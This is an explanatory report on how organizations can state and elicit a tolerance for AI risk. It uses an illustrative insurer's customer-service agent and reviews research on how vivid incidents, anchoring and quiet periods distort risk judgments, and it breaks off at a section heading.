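# How to elicit an organization's tolerance for AI risk without letting vivid incidents decide the answer

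## What it means to state a risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the most risk of a stated kind that an organization will accept. Some industries have worked under such limits for decades. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites two examples. In United States aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and the companies have to meet it. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

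Most companies that use or build artificial intelligence are not given such a number. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, now under revision. In the framework's chapter on basic concepts, *Framing Risk* (2023), NIST declines to prescribe a tolerance and wants each organization to define its own where no law or industry rule supplies one.

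Someone has to ask the organization's leaders how much harm they will accept, and turn the answers into rules. Elicitation is a structured way of asking people for judgments or preferences so that a decision can be based on the answers. It is hard because people overrate harms that come easily to mind (availability) and drift toward the first number they hear (anchoring).

### The terms, and an illustrative insurer

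Take an illustrative insurer, invented for the purpose. Its AI agent answers 2 million customer messages a year. Unreviewed, the agent would seriously disclose private data about once per million messages, for instance by sending one customer's medical history to another. That comes to 2 serious disclosures a year. Now suppose an employee reads every reply before it goes out, and that this review catches 99% of the disclosures. One in a hundred still gets through:

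2,000,000 messages × 1/1,000,000 × 0.01 = 0.02 disclosures a year,

or one every fifty years on average. Both figures, 2 and 0.02, are risk estimates: judgments of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The second is also the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Neither figure settles how many disclosures the insurer is willing to accept.

Risk appetite, the broadest of the relevant terms, means the kinds and overall amount of risk an organization is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. The insurer in the example might have a fair appetite for the risk of clumsy answers, since the agent makes service faster, but very little for the risk of harm to customers' privacy. A risk tolerance has to be specific enough to check against, such as "no more than one serious disclosure in ten years".

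Risk capacity is the most loss an organization could survive, regardless of how much it is willing to accept. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2013), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, wants banks and insurers to consider capacity alongside their appetite, their limits and the risks they currently run. But capacity is a weak guide for harms to other people. A rich insurer could survive leaking many customers' medical histories, and the customers would bear most of the damage.

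A risk threshold is a level of estimated risk above which an activity must stop or be made safer. A restriction is any limit that follows from a threshold, such as human review, a cap on use, a delayed release, or a ban.

The illustrative insurer has not yet chosen a tolerance. If it will accept one serious disclosure a year, or one every ten years, the agent passes only with review. If it will accept only one every hundred years, even full review is not enough, and the insurer would have to halve the number of messages, find a better agent or do without one.

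### Standards use "risk tolerance" in different senses

Anyone who looks the term up will find several definitions, and the differences are large enough to cause mistakes.

One way of defining risk tolerance comes from COSO, a body sponsored by five accounting, auditing and finance associations. Its guidance paper *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012) defines tolerance as the "acceptable level of variation relative to achievement of a specific objective". In one of its examples, a university facing a 10% budget cut accepts a fall of up to 5% in its teaching evaluations. In another, a hospital aims to treat every emergency patient within two hours but accepts that, 5% of the time, patients whose lives are not in danger may wait up to four hours.

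In this usage, the appetite is the limit and the tolerance is the flexibility around it, which is nearly the reverse of how many people understand the words. For example, a lender in the same guidance wants loan losses of no more than 0.25% of its portfolio and expects significant corrective action if they exceed 0.28%. But Rittenberg and Martens also give examples that are simple maximums, such as an investor who won't accept more than a 25% chance of losing over half its capital, so their guidance supports both readings.

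The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) treats risk tolerance as an attitude. Its current vocabulary, reprinted in full in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines it as "readiness to bear the residual risk" in order to achieve objectives. NIST adapted its definition from the older ISO Guide 73, which had nearly the same wording, but NIST wrote only "the risk", without specifying whether it meant the risk before or after safeguards. NIST may not have intended any difference, but for the illustrative insurer the two readings differ by a factor of a hundred, with 2 disclosures a year before safeguards and 0.02 after.

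NIST's online glossary lists several definitions of risk tolerance, one of which does specify the risk remaining after a response. In the playbook that accompanies the AI framework, NIST's *Map* describes tolerance as the level and type of risk an organization is willing to accept, which is nearly ISO's definition of appetite. Its practical advice is more precise than its definition. It recommends that organizations identify a maximum level of risk above which they will not deploy a system, or will retire it early.

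From here on, this report uses "tolerance" to mean that maximum, following Boultwood (2025), who defines it as "the specific maximum risk an organization is willing to take". We can check whether an estimated risk exceeds a maximum, but not whether it exceeds a "readiness". Defining tolerance as acceptable variation around a target works well for waiting times, but not for privacy leaks, because an insurer has no target number of leaks.

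The words "of a stated kind" are equally important. ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, gives the example of a travel company with a customer-service chatbot. The company's tolerance statement allows an error rate below 1% for bookings and inquiries, and a later step in the example aims for incorrect responses in less than 0.5% of interactions. For the illustrative insurer's 2 million messages, a 0.5% error rate would permit 10,000 wrong answers a year. Two serious disclosures would barely affect that rate, because it counts a wrong opening hour and a leaked medical history as one error each. A usable tolerance therefore specifies the harm, the period or number of tasks it covers, and whether the figure applies before or after safeguards.

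### From question to restriction

Imposing a restriction on an AI system is the last of four steps. First, someone asks the people entitled to answer a question such as how many serious disclosures in ten years they would accept in exchange for the faster service. Their answer, once it is specific enough, is the stated tolerance. Staff then work out the threshold, which is the estimated level of risk at which the organization has to act.

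Boultwood describes thresholds as levels fixed in advance to keep risks within tolerance. The threshold should usually be somewhat stricter than the tolerance, because estimates can be wrong. Ziosi and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin for this reason. The margin must allow for tests that miss some of what a model can do, improvements after the assessment, and people getting around the safeguards.

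Rittenberg and Martens say that management should develop the risk appetite, the board should review and agree to it, and management should then set tolerances for the units below. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) describe three levels in *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*. Senior leaders declare the appetite, leaders at the top or in the business units interpret it as tolerances, and the people who run each system choose the controls. In their retail example, senior leaders want as few disruptions as possible on websites that customers use. Regional managers may then permit outages of up to 4 hours for no more than 5% of customers. The website's owner checks how often the local power supply has failed before deciding whether to buy a backup generator.

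Delegation of that sort suits website outages. For serious harm to customers, the tolerance is better settled at the top, since a unit manager who pays for human review out of the unit's own budget has an obvious reason to find it unnecessary. With that adjustment, a sensible division of the work looks like this:

| Step | Company that uses AI | Company that builds AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the question | Risk officer or outside facilitator | Safety or policy team, or outside facilitator |
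| State the tolerance | Senior management, with the board's agreement | The same, within any limit a regulator sets |
| Estimate the risk | Security and data staff, using the vendor's test results and the company's own logs | Evaluation and risk-modelling teams, with outside evaluators |
| Set the threshold | Risk team and head of the business unit | Safety team |
| Impose the restriction | System owner: human review, usage caps, switching the system off | Executives who decide on release: added safeguards, limited or delayed release, no release |

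The estimating step is harder for a company that builds AI than for the illustrative insurer, which can count its messages and read its logs. A developer sells one model to thousands of customers and, as NIST points out, often does not know how they will use it. This is one reason the developers of the most advanced models mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that trigger required safeguards, as a stand-in for risk thresholds. A developer's restrictions also have to cover use by its own staff. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that far less is known about how they make decisions about internal use.

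When the estimated risk exceeds the tolerance, Quinn and colleagues would first have staff try to reduce the risk with controls, or share it through insurance or a contractor. If that fails, the people running the system may renegotiate the tolerance with the business leaders. If no affordable treatment brings the risk to an acceptable level, the organization must avoid the risk, which may mean redesigning the service.

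Renegotiating a tolerance is legitimate, since people often learn how much it costs to meet a limit only when they try. It is also the weakest step in the process, because a tolerance that is loosened whenever safeguards prove expensive has no effect on what the company does. NIST advises keeping decisions to proceed or stop independent of stakeholders' financial and reputational interests, which is hard when the company sets its own limit. At the least, any change should require the agreement of the people who stated the tolerance, and they should record that cost was the reason.

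### What an incident can and cannot change

A risk tolerance is a preference, so evidence such as a count of past leaks can't show it to be wrong the way it can with a risk estimate, which is a belief about the world. Standard risk management keeps the two separate. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organization first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then analyses the risk, then compares the result with those criteria.

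An incident is evidence about likelihood or severity, so it is relevant to the estimate. Suppose that in the first year of full review, one serious disclosure gets past the illustrative insurer's staff. If the estimate of 0.02 a year is right, the chance of this happening in any one year is about 2%. If tired reviewers catch only 90% of disclosures, they will miss an expected 0.2 a year, and the chance is about 18%. The incident is roughly nine times as probable under the second assumption, so the insurer has good reason to check its reviewers.

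Suppose the check confirms the 90%. The estimate would then be one disclosure every five years, ten times the earlier rate, but the directors' tolerance would be unchanged. If the directors had accepted one disclosure in ten years, the agent would now be over the limit and the insurer would have to tighten its safeguards. If they had accepted one a year, the agent would still be within the limit.

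The incident does not automatically justify accepting fewer disclosures than before, but it can teach people how much a harm matters to them. Suppose the directors accepted one disclosure in ten years, knowing what a disclosure might do, including that a violent former partner could learn a customer's new address. Then this happens, and a director spends an afternoon with the customer, who has had to move house again. The directors have learned nothing new about the frequency or consequences of disclosures, but they may find that they would give up far more to prevent one than they had supposed. A board that is only reacting to a recent shock would also ask for a stricter limit, so the two cases are hard to tell apart at first. If the directors still hold this view months later, and would apply the stricter limit equally to customers they will never meet, they have a sound reason to lower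 the tolerance.

A tolerance stated as a count, such as one disclosure in ten years, depends on how much harm the directors expect each disclosure to do. If they had pictured embarrassment and legal letters, and an incident reveals physical danger, they underestimated the severity. If the average disclosure does twice the harm they assumed, they would have to halve the count, to one in twenty years, to keep the total harm where they wanted it. They would be correcting an estimate while caring about customers as much as before. This kind of correction is easy to recognize when the tolerance statement describes the harm in some detail.

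An organization may also have reason to revise its tolerance when no incident has occurred. NIST expects tolerances to change as AI systems, policies and norms change, and a new law can suddenly lower one.

In conversation, people mix the two inputs together. The Bureau of Indian Standards calls this mixture "risk perception", an interested party's view of a risk, which reflects knowledge and beliefs along with needs and values. A director who is asked "How worried are you about the AI agent?" will answer with a perception, and nobody can tell afterwards how much of it was a forecast. Separating the inputs takes two questions. The people who have read the logs are best placed to say how often the agent will leak private data, and the directors are best placed to say how often the company would accept a leak.

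## How vivid incidents change judgments of risk

A director who has just read about a chatbot leaking medical records will probably rate the chance of a leak at their own company higher than they did a week earlier. Some of that change may be justified, since the news is evidence, but some comes from the way people search their memories. Psychologists have been measuring this effect since the early 1970s, and economists have since found signs of it in decisions about real money.

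Availability, the recency effect and anchoring can occur separately and call for different corrections, but people in organizations often say that a board is "anchored" on an incident without distinguishing among the three.

### Availability, recency and anchoring

Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in 1973 with four recorded lists of 39 names each. Two lists mixed 19 very famous women with 20 less famous men, and the other two mixed 19 very famous men with 20 less famous women. Listeners who were asked to write down the names they remembered recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 very famous ones but only 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 listeners were asked whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the very famous names.

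These listeners had all the information they needed, and each list took less than 80 seconds, so no name was much more recent than another. The famous names were just easier to recall. Similarly, the illustrative insurer's agent might give thousands of customers a wrong opening hour in a year and disclose one medical history. A year later, every director can describe the disclosure, but nobody remembers any particular wrong opening hour.

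The recency effect means giving recent events more weight than equally informative older ones. It often works through availability, because recent events are easier to recall, but it can also happen without relying on memory. For example, a risk officer overweights recent events by calculating the leak rate from the last twelve months of logs and leaving out the nine years before. An event can also be easy to recall without being recent, as the Chernobyl accident still is for many people.

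Anchoring is the effect of a number on a later estimate. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

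An incident is an anchor in this sense only if it supplies a number, though a report without one may be just as frightening. Suppose a newspaper reports that a competitor's agent exposed 40,000 customer files, and someone then asks the insurer's directors how many files a leak at their own company might expose. The reported figure will pull their answers toward it, even if the competitor is twenty times larger.

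Anchoring can also make people complacent. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Bar-Hillel in which people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries, putting each marble back, from a bag that was one-tenth red. Most preferred the single draw, which wins 50% of the time, although the seven tries win 52%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from the one-in-ten chance and don't adjust far enough upward. The insurer's directors face a more extreme version of this problem. The unreviewed agent makes a serious disclosure of private data about once per million messages, which sounds negligible, but over 2 million messages the chance of at least one such disclosure is about 86%.

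### Judged causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Even among causes with similar death tolls, they overestimated some and underestimated others. The overestimated causes seemed to be the sensational ones, such as tornadoes, floods and homicide, while the underestimated ones included asthma, diabetes and stroke. Participants were unable to correct for these biases even when the researchers told them to avoid the likely sources.

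The researchers suspected that news coverage was skewing people's judgments of risk. In the local newspaper they examined, homicide received 9.6 times as many reports as suicide, although it killed 23% fewer people. This became a standard textbook example of availability, in which readers think dramatic deaths are common because newspapers report them and readers remember them.

That explanation has not held up well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, pointed out that the 1978 team never tested the difference between dramatic and undramatic causes statistically. Pachur tested it with the original data from 74 Americans and two later studies that asked 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland about the same causes. The media overreported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the American participants clearly overestimated them. With the three datasets combined,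 the evidence favored no difference between dramatic and undramatic causes by about seven to one.

The number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among those they knew did predict their estimates in every dataset. This supports some form of availability, but people seem to discount examples they know only from the news. Pachur's analysis compares rankings of causes, averaged over participants, so it could miss smaller distortions. It also concerns familiar ways to die, about which people have had a lifetime to form a view, and doesn't show how people react in the weeks after a shocking event. Still, it is a reason to expect that a leak at a director's own company, or at one where the director has friends, will have more influence than one the director only read about in the news.

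### What people did after floods and hurricanes

Buying insurance costs money, unlike giving an estimate in an experiment. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2014) used flood insurance purchases to track how Americans respond to floods. Homeowners decide every year whether to buy the insurance. The federal government sets the price, and a flood does not change what a homeowner pays, so a jump in sales after a flood is hard to explain by a change in the policy on offer.

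Gallagher found that in communities that suffered a large flood between 1990 and 2007, flood insurance policies per person rose by 8% in the year of the flood, compared with the year before. The increase peaked at 9% a year later and then declined steadily. After nine years, he could no longer distinguish it from zero.

Flood insurance take-up also rose in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with the flooded ones. The increase was about 3%, a third of the increase in the flooded communities. It did not depend on how far away the flood was or on whether the flood had struck the county whose flood history most resembled their own, though both should matter to a homeowner trying to learn from a flood elsewhere. This result also does not fit easily with Pachur's, since local television news evidently did change behavior. Perhaps people discount the news when they rank long-familiar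 dangers but react to it when a local station shows flooding in a nearby town.

Gallagher assumes that a flood doesn't mean the risk has gone up, because the official flood maps had hardly changed since the 1970s and early 1980s, and a statistical test showed no tendency for floods to follow one another from year to year. New flood defenses probably don't explain why homeowners bought insurance and later dropped it. Most large defenses date from before 1980, and the same rise and fall in coverage appeared again when a second flood hit the same community.

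Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, asked whether people who manage risk professionally behave any differently. They studied cash, which companies hold partly as protection against sudden losses. Their sample had almost 12,000 American firms and 15 hurricanes that each did more than $5 billion of damage. They compared firms headquartered just outside the disaster area, in counties on average 35 miles from the nearest affected one, with firms farther away.

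After a hurricane, managers at nearby firms built up cash. Two to three quarters later, they held about $15 million more than they otherwise would have. The extra cash then shrank and was gone within 21 months. Over the same period, the firms became more likely to mention hurricanes as a risk in their regulatory filings, but that effect had also disappeared after two years.

The managers reacted far more strongly than the danger warranted. A hurricane costs the average firm it hits about $14 million in market value, and the nearby firms had roughly a 6% chance of being hit, so the expected loss was 0.06 × $14 million, or about $0.8 million. The managers had set aside slightly more than the full $14 million, as if a hurricane were certain. Investors valued the additional cash at a discount.

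Dessaint and Matray tried to rule out a real change in risk. The number of hurricanes reaching the US mainland has shown no trend since 1850, and a nearby hurricane did not make a county more likely to be hit in the following two years. Disruption to the local economy could not easily explain the result either, because firms in other hurricane-prone places, on average 444 miles from the disaster, also raised their cash holdings. American firms in earthquake zones did the same after violent earthquakes abroad, which are no evidence about the danger at home. The effect vanished the third time a hurricane passed close to the same firm, whereas damage to the local economy should have mattered every time.

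Large firms reacted less than small ones. Dessaint and Matray attribute this partly to large firms having easier credit and depending less on one region, and partly to their making more decisions in committees. The committee explanation is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a good procedure might reduce the effect, but the study didn't test one.

The effect also appears in shareholder votes. Fich and Xu (2025), in *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?*, examined 357,649 votes on environmental proposals. Mutual funds headquartered in areas recently hit by a hurricane were more likely to support these proposals, even at companies the hurricane hadn't affected. A board voting on a stricter limit for its AI agent just after a leak elsewhere is in a similar position.

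These field studies share a weakness here because they observe only actions. A homeowner may buy insurance because a flood now seems more likely or because it now seems more dreadful, and only the first is a change in the risk estimate. Cai and Song (2015), in *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take-up Decisions?*, tried to separate these possibilities. They had farmers play an insurance game with simulated disasters, then offered them real weather insurance. Playing the game raised purchases by 46% without changing the farmers' attitudes to risk or their beliefs about how likely a disaster was, and Cai and Song attribute the effect to the experience itself.

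If that result carries over to boardrooms, asking directors separately about likelihood and tolerance will miss some of an incident's effect. They could give the same answers before and after the incident and still vote differently on whether to switch the agent off. Cai and Song also told some farmers the actual probability of a disaster. That increased purchases too, and among farmers who received both treatments, the number had more influence than the game. This is a single experiment about crops and weather, but it suggests that experience does not always override a plainly stated probability.

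### Quiet periods distort judgment too

People's calmer judgment of a risk before an incident may be too low, which is a reason not to ignore incidents altogether. Many economists think that Americans buy too little flood insurance in ordinary years, and Gallagher notes that the rise after a flood may therefore leave homeowners better off. Dessaint and Matray found that firms at moderate risk of hurricanes normally hold no more cash than firms at no risk. They caution that other differences between the firms could explain this, but it is consistent with managers neglecting a danger until it is on the news.

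*Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports a laboratory experiment that produced this neglect. Two groups faced the same gambles. One group read the odds, while the other had to discover them by pressing buttons that each showed one sample outcome per press. They could sample for as long as they liked before choosing. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Among people who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, in effect buying insurance, compared with only 28% of those who had sampled.

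Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Someone who tries the risky option seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss, and may reasonably wonder whether it exists. Organizations learn about rare harms in much the same way, but from fewer samples. If the illustrative insurer's reviewers are tired and miss an average of 0.2 serious disclosures a year, the insurer has a 37% chance of going five years without missing one. The directors would then have paid for a team of reviewers every month for five years without being able to point to anything the team had prevented.

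A long period without incidents can change how much risk people will accept, as well as their estimate of the risk. Directors who haven't dealt with a disclosure for years may picture an apologetic letter rather than a customer in danger, and people accept more of a harm they picture as mild. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, warn that teams building AI systems can similarly come to accept more risk when they repeatedly decide to go ahead despite known concerns, even though no single decision seems important at the time.

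Near misses can make people more willing to take a risk, even though they are evidence of danger. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might damage it. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms were more willing to drive on, although the stated chance of damage was the same.

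Dessaint and Matray also describe a hurricane that passes close by as a near miss, but the managers they studied became more cautious. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on what people remember. The rover's operators remembered a machine that had survived, while the managers had watched other firms get hit. When a reviewer at the insurer stops a disclosure at the last moment, the directors could take it as proof that the safeguard works or as a sign that the agent is still trying to send medical histories to strangers. Their interpretation may depend on how the incident report describes the event.

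Near misses are useful for the estimate in either case. Full review that catches 99% of disclosures lets one through every fifty years on average, so measuring the rate by waiting for leaks would take far too long. But the same reviewers should catch about two disclosures a year. If they catch eight, the agent has probably got worse, and the insurer can find that out within a year, before anyone is harmed.

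### How far an incident should move the estimate

A rational person who doesn't know the true rate of floods or leaks should raise their estimate after seeing one, so perhaps the homeowners and managers were only learning. That is a serious objection to calling any of this a bias.

Whether they were can be checked, because learning has a size. The standard tool for counts of rare events is the gamma-Poisson model. It assumes that events arrive independently at a constant but unknown rate. It represents what someone believes about that rate as if it were a record: *a* events in *b* years, which gives an estimate of *a*/*b*. After *k* more events in *t* more years, the new estimate is

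(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *t*).

Suppose the illustrative insurer based its figure of 0.02 disclosures a year on similar companies with full review, which together had 2 serious disclosures in 100 company-years (for example, ten companies observed for ten years). If there is one more in the next 10 company-years, the estimate rises to 3/110, or about 0.027 a year. That is an increase of a little over a third, from one disclosure every 50 years to about one every 37.

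Now suppose there is no such record, and 0.02 is an informed guess by the security staff. They think it deserves about as much weight as 10 company-years of observation. In the model, the guess counts as 0.2 disclosures in 10 company-years, which expresses a low rate held with little confidence. After one disclosure in the next 10 company-years, the estimate triples to 1.2/20, or 0.06.

| What the starting rate of 0.02 rests on | After 10 more company-years with one disclosure | After 10 more company-years with none |
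| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 disclosures in 100 company-years | 3/110 ≈ 0.027 | 2/110 ≈ 0.018 |
| A guess worth 0.2 disclosures in 10 company-years | 1.2/20 = 0.06 | 0.2/20 = 0.01 |

The difference could decide whether the agent stays in use. If the directors tolerate one disclosure every twenty-five years, or 0.04 a year, the insurer with the long record is still within its limit after the incident and the insurer with the guess is over it, though neither is overreacting. The last column shows that a thin record also magnifies the effect of good news, since ten quiet company-years would halve the guess but barely change the estimate based on a hundred.

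People are bad at noticing this difference. *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, a technical report by Tversky and Kahneman (1973), describes an urn of red and white balls, two-thirds of one color and one-third of the other. One person draws 4 red balls and 1 white, and another draws 12 red and 8 white. Most people think the first draw is stronger evidence that the urn is mainly red, because the proportion of red is higher. But the odds that it is mainly red are 8 to 1 after the first draw and 16 to 1 after the second. If directors treat evidence in the same way, they will react about equally to an incident whether they have ten years of earlier evidence or a hundred.

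A story can also make people ignore the record altogether. In another experiment in the same report, people estimated the chance that a man was an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some knew that he came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that he came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. When they had no description of him, they used these numbers correctly. But when they read a sketch of a well-liked, promising man of 30 that gave no hint of his profession, both sets of people put the chance at 50%. In the same way, a detailed account of one leak, with names and a photograph, can make people ignore a hundred company-years of data.

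In the hurricane study, Dessaint and Matray make a similar calculation for a hypothetical manager who initially puts the annual chance of a hurricane at 6%, give or take 3 percentage points. In a gamma-Poisson model, that is equivalent to having seen 4 hurricanes in about 67 years. One more hurricane raises the estimate to roughly 7.5%. Each quiet year after that lowers it only slightly, and by their estimate it would take 8.3 quiet years to undo half of the increase. The managers in the study undid all of it in 21 months, which is sooner than they would have if they had learned something that justified more caution.

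Gallagher reaches a similar conclusion about the homeowners. Simulated homeowners who gave equal weight to every flood since 1958 reacted less sharply than the real ones, and their reaction faded more slowly. The simulation fitted much better when old floods gradually lost weight. Discounting old events in this way reduces the amount of evidence behind a judgment. Someone who worked through the insurer's 100 company-years in order, and reduced the weight of each by a tenth with each company-year that followed, would end up with the equivalent of about 10 company-years and 0.2 disclosures, as in the second row of the table.

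Gallagher avoids calling this forgetting, because people moving house could also explain it. If new residents consider only the floods they have lived through, insurance in a town can fall even if nobody there has forgotten the last flood. The evidence for this is mixed. Insurance fell back faster in growing towns, but counties with many newcomers did not react more strongly to floods. A company can lose its experience in the same way if the staff who dealt with the last disclosure leave and nobody has written down what happened.

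An incident is much stronger evidence about the insurer's reviewers than a quiet year is. By the insurer's own numbers, one disclosure in a year is about nine times as probable if the reviewers catch 90% of disclosures as it is if they catch 99%. A year without a disclosure is only 1.2 times as probable if they catch 99% as it is if they catch 90%. It would therefore take about twelve quiet years to offset the evidence from one year with a disclosure. A board that is alarmed after an incident and relaxed again two years later may have judged the risk more accurately when it was alarmed.

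A reaction to an event is sound if it is in proportion to the record, depends on how relevant the event was, and fades no faster than new evidence comes in. The managers' reactions were out of proportion and faded too fast. The homeowners in dry towns reacted more than the event's relevance to them justified, and the reaction among homeowners in general faded too fast, either because they forgot or because they moved.

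### When one incident should count for more

The gamma-Poisson model assumes a constant rate, which will often be false for AI systems. The chance of a flood in a given town hardly changed over Gallagher's period, so a flood in 1960 was as informative as one in 1990. But an insurer that replaced the AI model behind its agent last month has reason to give less weight to everything it saw before, so what looks like a recency effect may be good judgment. The insurer should then discount last year's clean record as well as last year's disclosure, which makes its estimate less certain but not automatically lower.

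The model also treats each disclosure as an independent event. Sometimes an incident reveals a fault that many cases share, and counting it as one event then understates the risk. Suppose the insurer investigates its disclosure and finds that, since a recent update, the agent confuses customers who have the same name and date of birth. The reviewers see the reply but not the customer's file, so they can't catch the mistake. If 20 messages a year come from such customers and the agent picks the wrong file half the time, the insurer should expect 10 disclosures a year, whereas the formula gave 0.027 or 0.06. Once the insurer knows the cause, it should base its estimate on that instead of the old count.

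The same applies to incidents at other organizations. A leak at another insurer that began in a model both companies use is nearly as informative as a leak at the insurer itself, and it is relevant to every other company that uses that model. But if a hospital's chatbot leaked records because an employee had left a database open to the internet, the leak is hardly evidence about the insurer's agent, however upsetting the coverage. Homeowners in Gallagher's television markets did not make this distinction.

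An incident can also show that earlier incidents were undercounted. The insurer may have learned of the disclosure only because the customer complained. If about one in five affected customers complains, each known disclosure represents about five actual ones, and the earlier years that seemed quiet probably had disclosures that went unreported.

Finding the cause can also lower the estimate. If the insurer fixes the confusion over names and checks that the fix works, it has removed a source of disclosures that existed before anyone knew about it. Its agent may then be safer than it was before the incident, just when the directors are most inclined to ban it.

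### How much of this carries over to AI

The evidence that vivid incidents change judgments of AI risk comes from these other risks. Murphy and Matthews say that recent or memorable incidents have a disproportionate influence on those judgments, but they rely on general research about judgment, not on an experiment with AI. They think the main error in companies is instead to underestimate risks, because teams are optimistic and under pressure to deploy, and a team that reports a high risk may face a delay or have to pay for more controls.

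Vivid incidents are likely to have strong effects on judgments of AI risk. Most organizations have used AI for only a few years, so their records are thin, and few directors will know anyone an AI agent has harmed. Directors may therefore have few other memories to weigh against a first incident. Thin records also make overreaction harder to prove. Dessaint and Matray could say that managers had overreacted because they could compare the managers' response with a rate based on more than a century of hurricane records. There may be no such rate for a newly deployed agent, so a large change of mind after one bad event could be roughly justified by the evidence.

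Flood insurance purchases and cash reserves are also only indirect evidence about stated tolerance. A direct test would give half of a group of directors a detailed account of an AI incident that has no bearing on their own system, then ask all of them how often they expect their system to cause such a harm and, separately, how often they would accept it. Neither answer should differ much between the two halves. If the expected frequencies differed, the account would have led to mistaken estimates. A difference in the accepted frequencies could reflect a passing shock or a lasting change of mind, so the experimenters would have to ask again some months later.

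## Risk appetite statements, scales and matrices

Large organizations usually decide how much risk to accept through enterprise risk management, a single system for managing all their risks, from fraud to fires. Senior staff discuss each kind of risk in a workshop. The board then approves a written risk appetite statement, which gives each kind a level such as "cautious", and managers choose indicators and limits to match. The method is older than today's AI systems, and governments and companies now apply it to AI.

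### From the workshop to the limit

COSO's 2012 guidance, by Rittenberg and Martens, is for organizations of all kinds. According to the Journal of Accountancy, its main advice is to develop, communicate, monitor and update the risk appetite. Rittenberg and Martens later wrote COSO's *Risk Appetite*, which COSO (2020) announced as guidance on making appetite part of everyday decisions.

Banks and insurers have more detailed instructions in *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), which the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published after the global financial crisis exposed weaknesses in risk management. Under these principles, the chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer help draft the risk appetite statement, and the board approves it. The statement has to include numerical measures that managers can divide among business units. The resulting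 limits should be measurable and not "overly complicated, ambiguous, or subjective". Firms should not simply copy their competitors' limits or a regulator's minimum. For risks that are hard to quantify, such as damage to reputation, the FSB accepts qualitative boundaries if someone can monitor them.

For British public bodies, the Government Finance Function's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021) recommends facilitated sessions, mainly with senior managers, to agree on descriptions of acceptable behavior and outcomes. The board makes the final decision. For each kind of risk, the organization states an "optimal" position, the level it aims for, and a "tolerable" position, the level it is willing to operate with, which is close to a risk tolerance.

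The note supplemented HM Treasury's *Orange Book*, the British government's main guide to risk management. The Treasury deleted the note on 29 July 2026 as out of date, according to govukdiff (2026), a website that tracks changes to government pages. But the government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published six weeks later, includes the note's verbal scale.

The last step is to choose what to measure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) distinguishes key risk indicators, which track the source of the danger, from key control indicators, which track whether safeguards are strong enough. The insurer in the example could use the number of disclosures its reviewers catch each year as a risk indicator. For a control indicator, it could plant fake disclosures among the replies and measure how many the reviewers spot.

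### The scale from averse to eager

The British scale has five levels. The Finance Function wrote a description of each level for 13 kinds of risk, and the toolkit adapts these to AI. Shortened versions of two of them show how much the quality varies:

| Level | Legal risk, Government Finance Function | Security risk from AI, *AI Risk Management Toolkit* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Averse | Avoid anything open to challenge, even an unsuccessful one | No tolerance for risks that cause loss or damage |
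| Minimal | Be very sure of winning any challenge | Minimal appetite, with stringent security measures |
| Cautious | Be reasonably sure of winning | Accept limited risks to support business needs |
| Open | Likely to win, and the gain outweighs the harm | "Cautious acceptance" of risks to support business needs |
| Eager | Likely to lose, but the benefits could be exceptional | Willing to accept risks to support business needs |

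The legal column is usable because a lawyer can say whether the organization would probably win a legal challenge. In the security column, the description of the "open" level contains the word "cautious", which is the name of another level, and it is hard to think of a project that would pass at one and fail at the other.

Some descriptions make "averse", the strictest level, looser than "minimal". In the Finance Function's note, an organization "averse" to reputational risk has zero appetite for decisions with a "high chance" of repercussions, while a "minimal" one accepts only events with no chance of any significant repercussion. The toolkit has the same problem with more serious harms. An "averse" department has zero appetite for AI projects with a high chance of harming people's well-being or the safety of critical infrastructure, which taken literally allows a medium chance. At "minimal",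 the chance must be low and the project essential, so a department that chose "averse" to protect people would have adopted the looser rule.

Presumably nobody intended this. The mistake carried over from one document to the next, which suggests that people take the meaning from the label and seldom check the description.

### Tracing a statement to its limits

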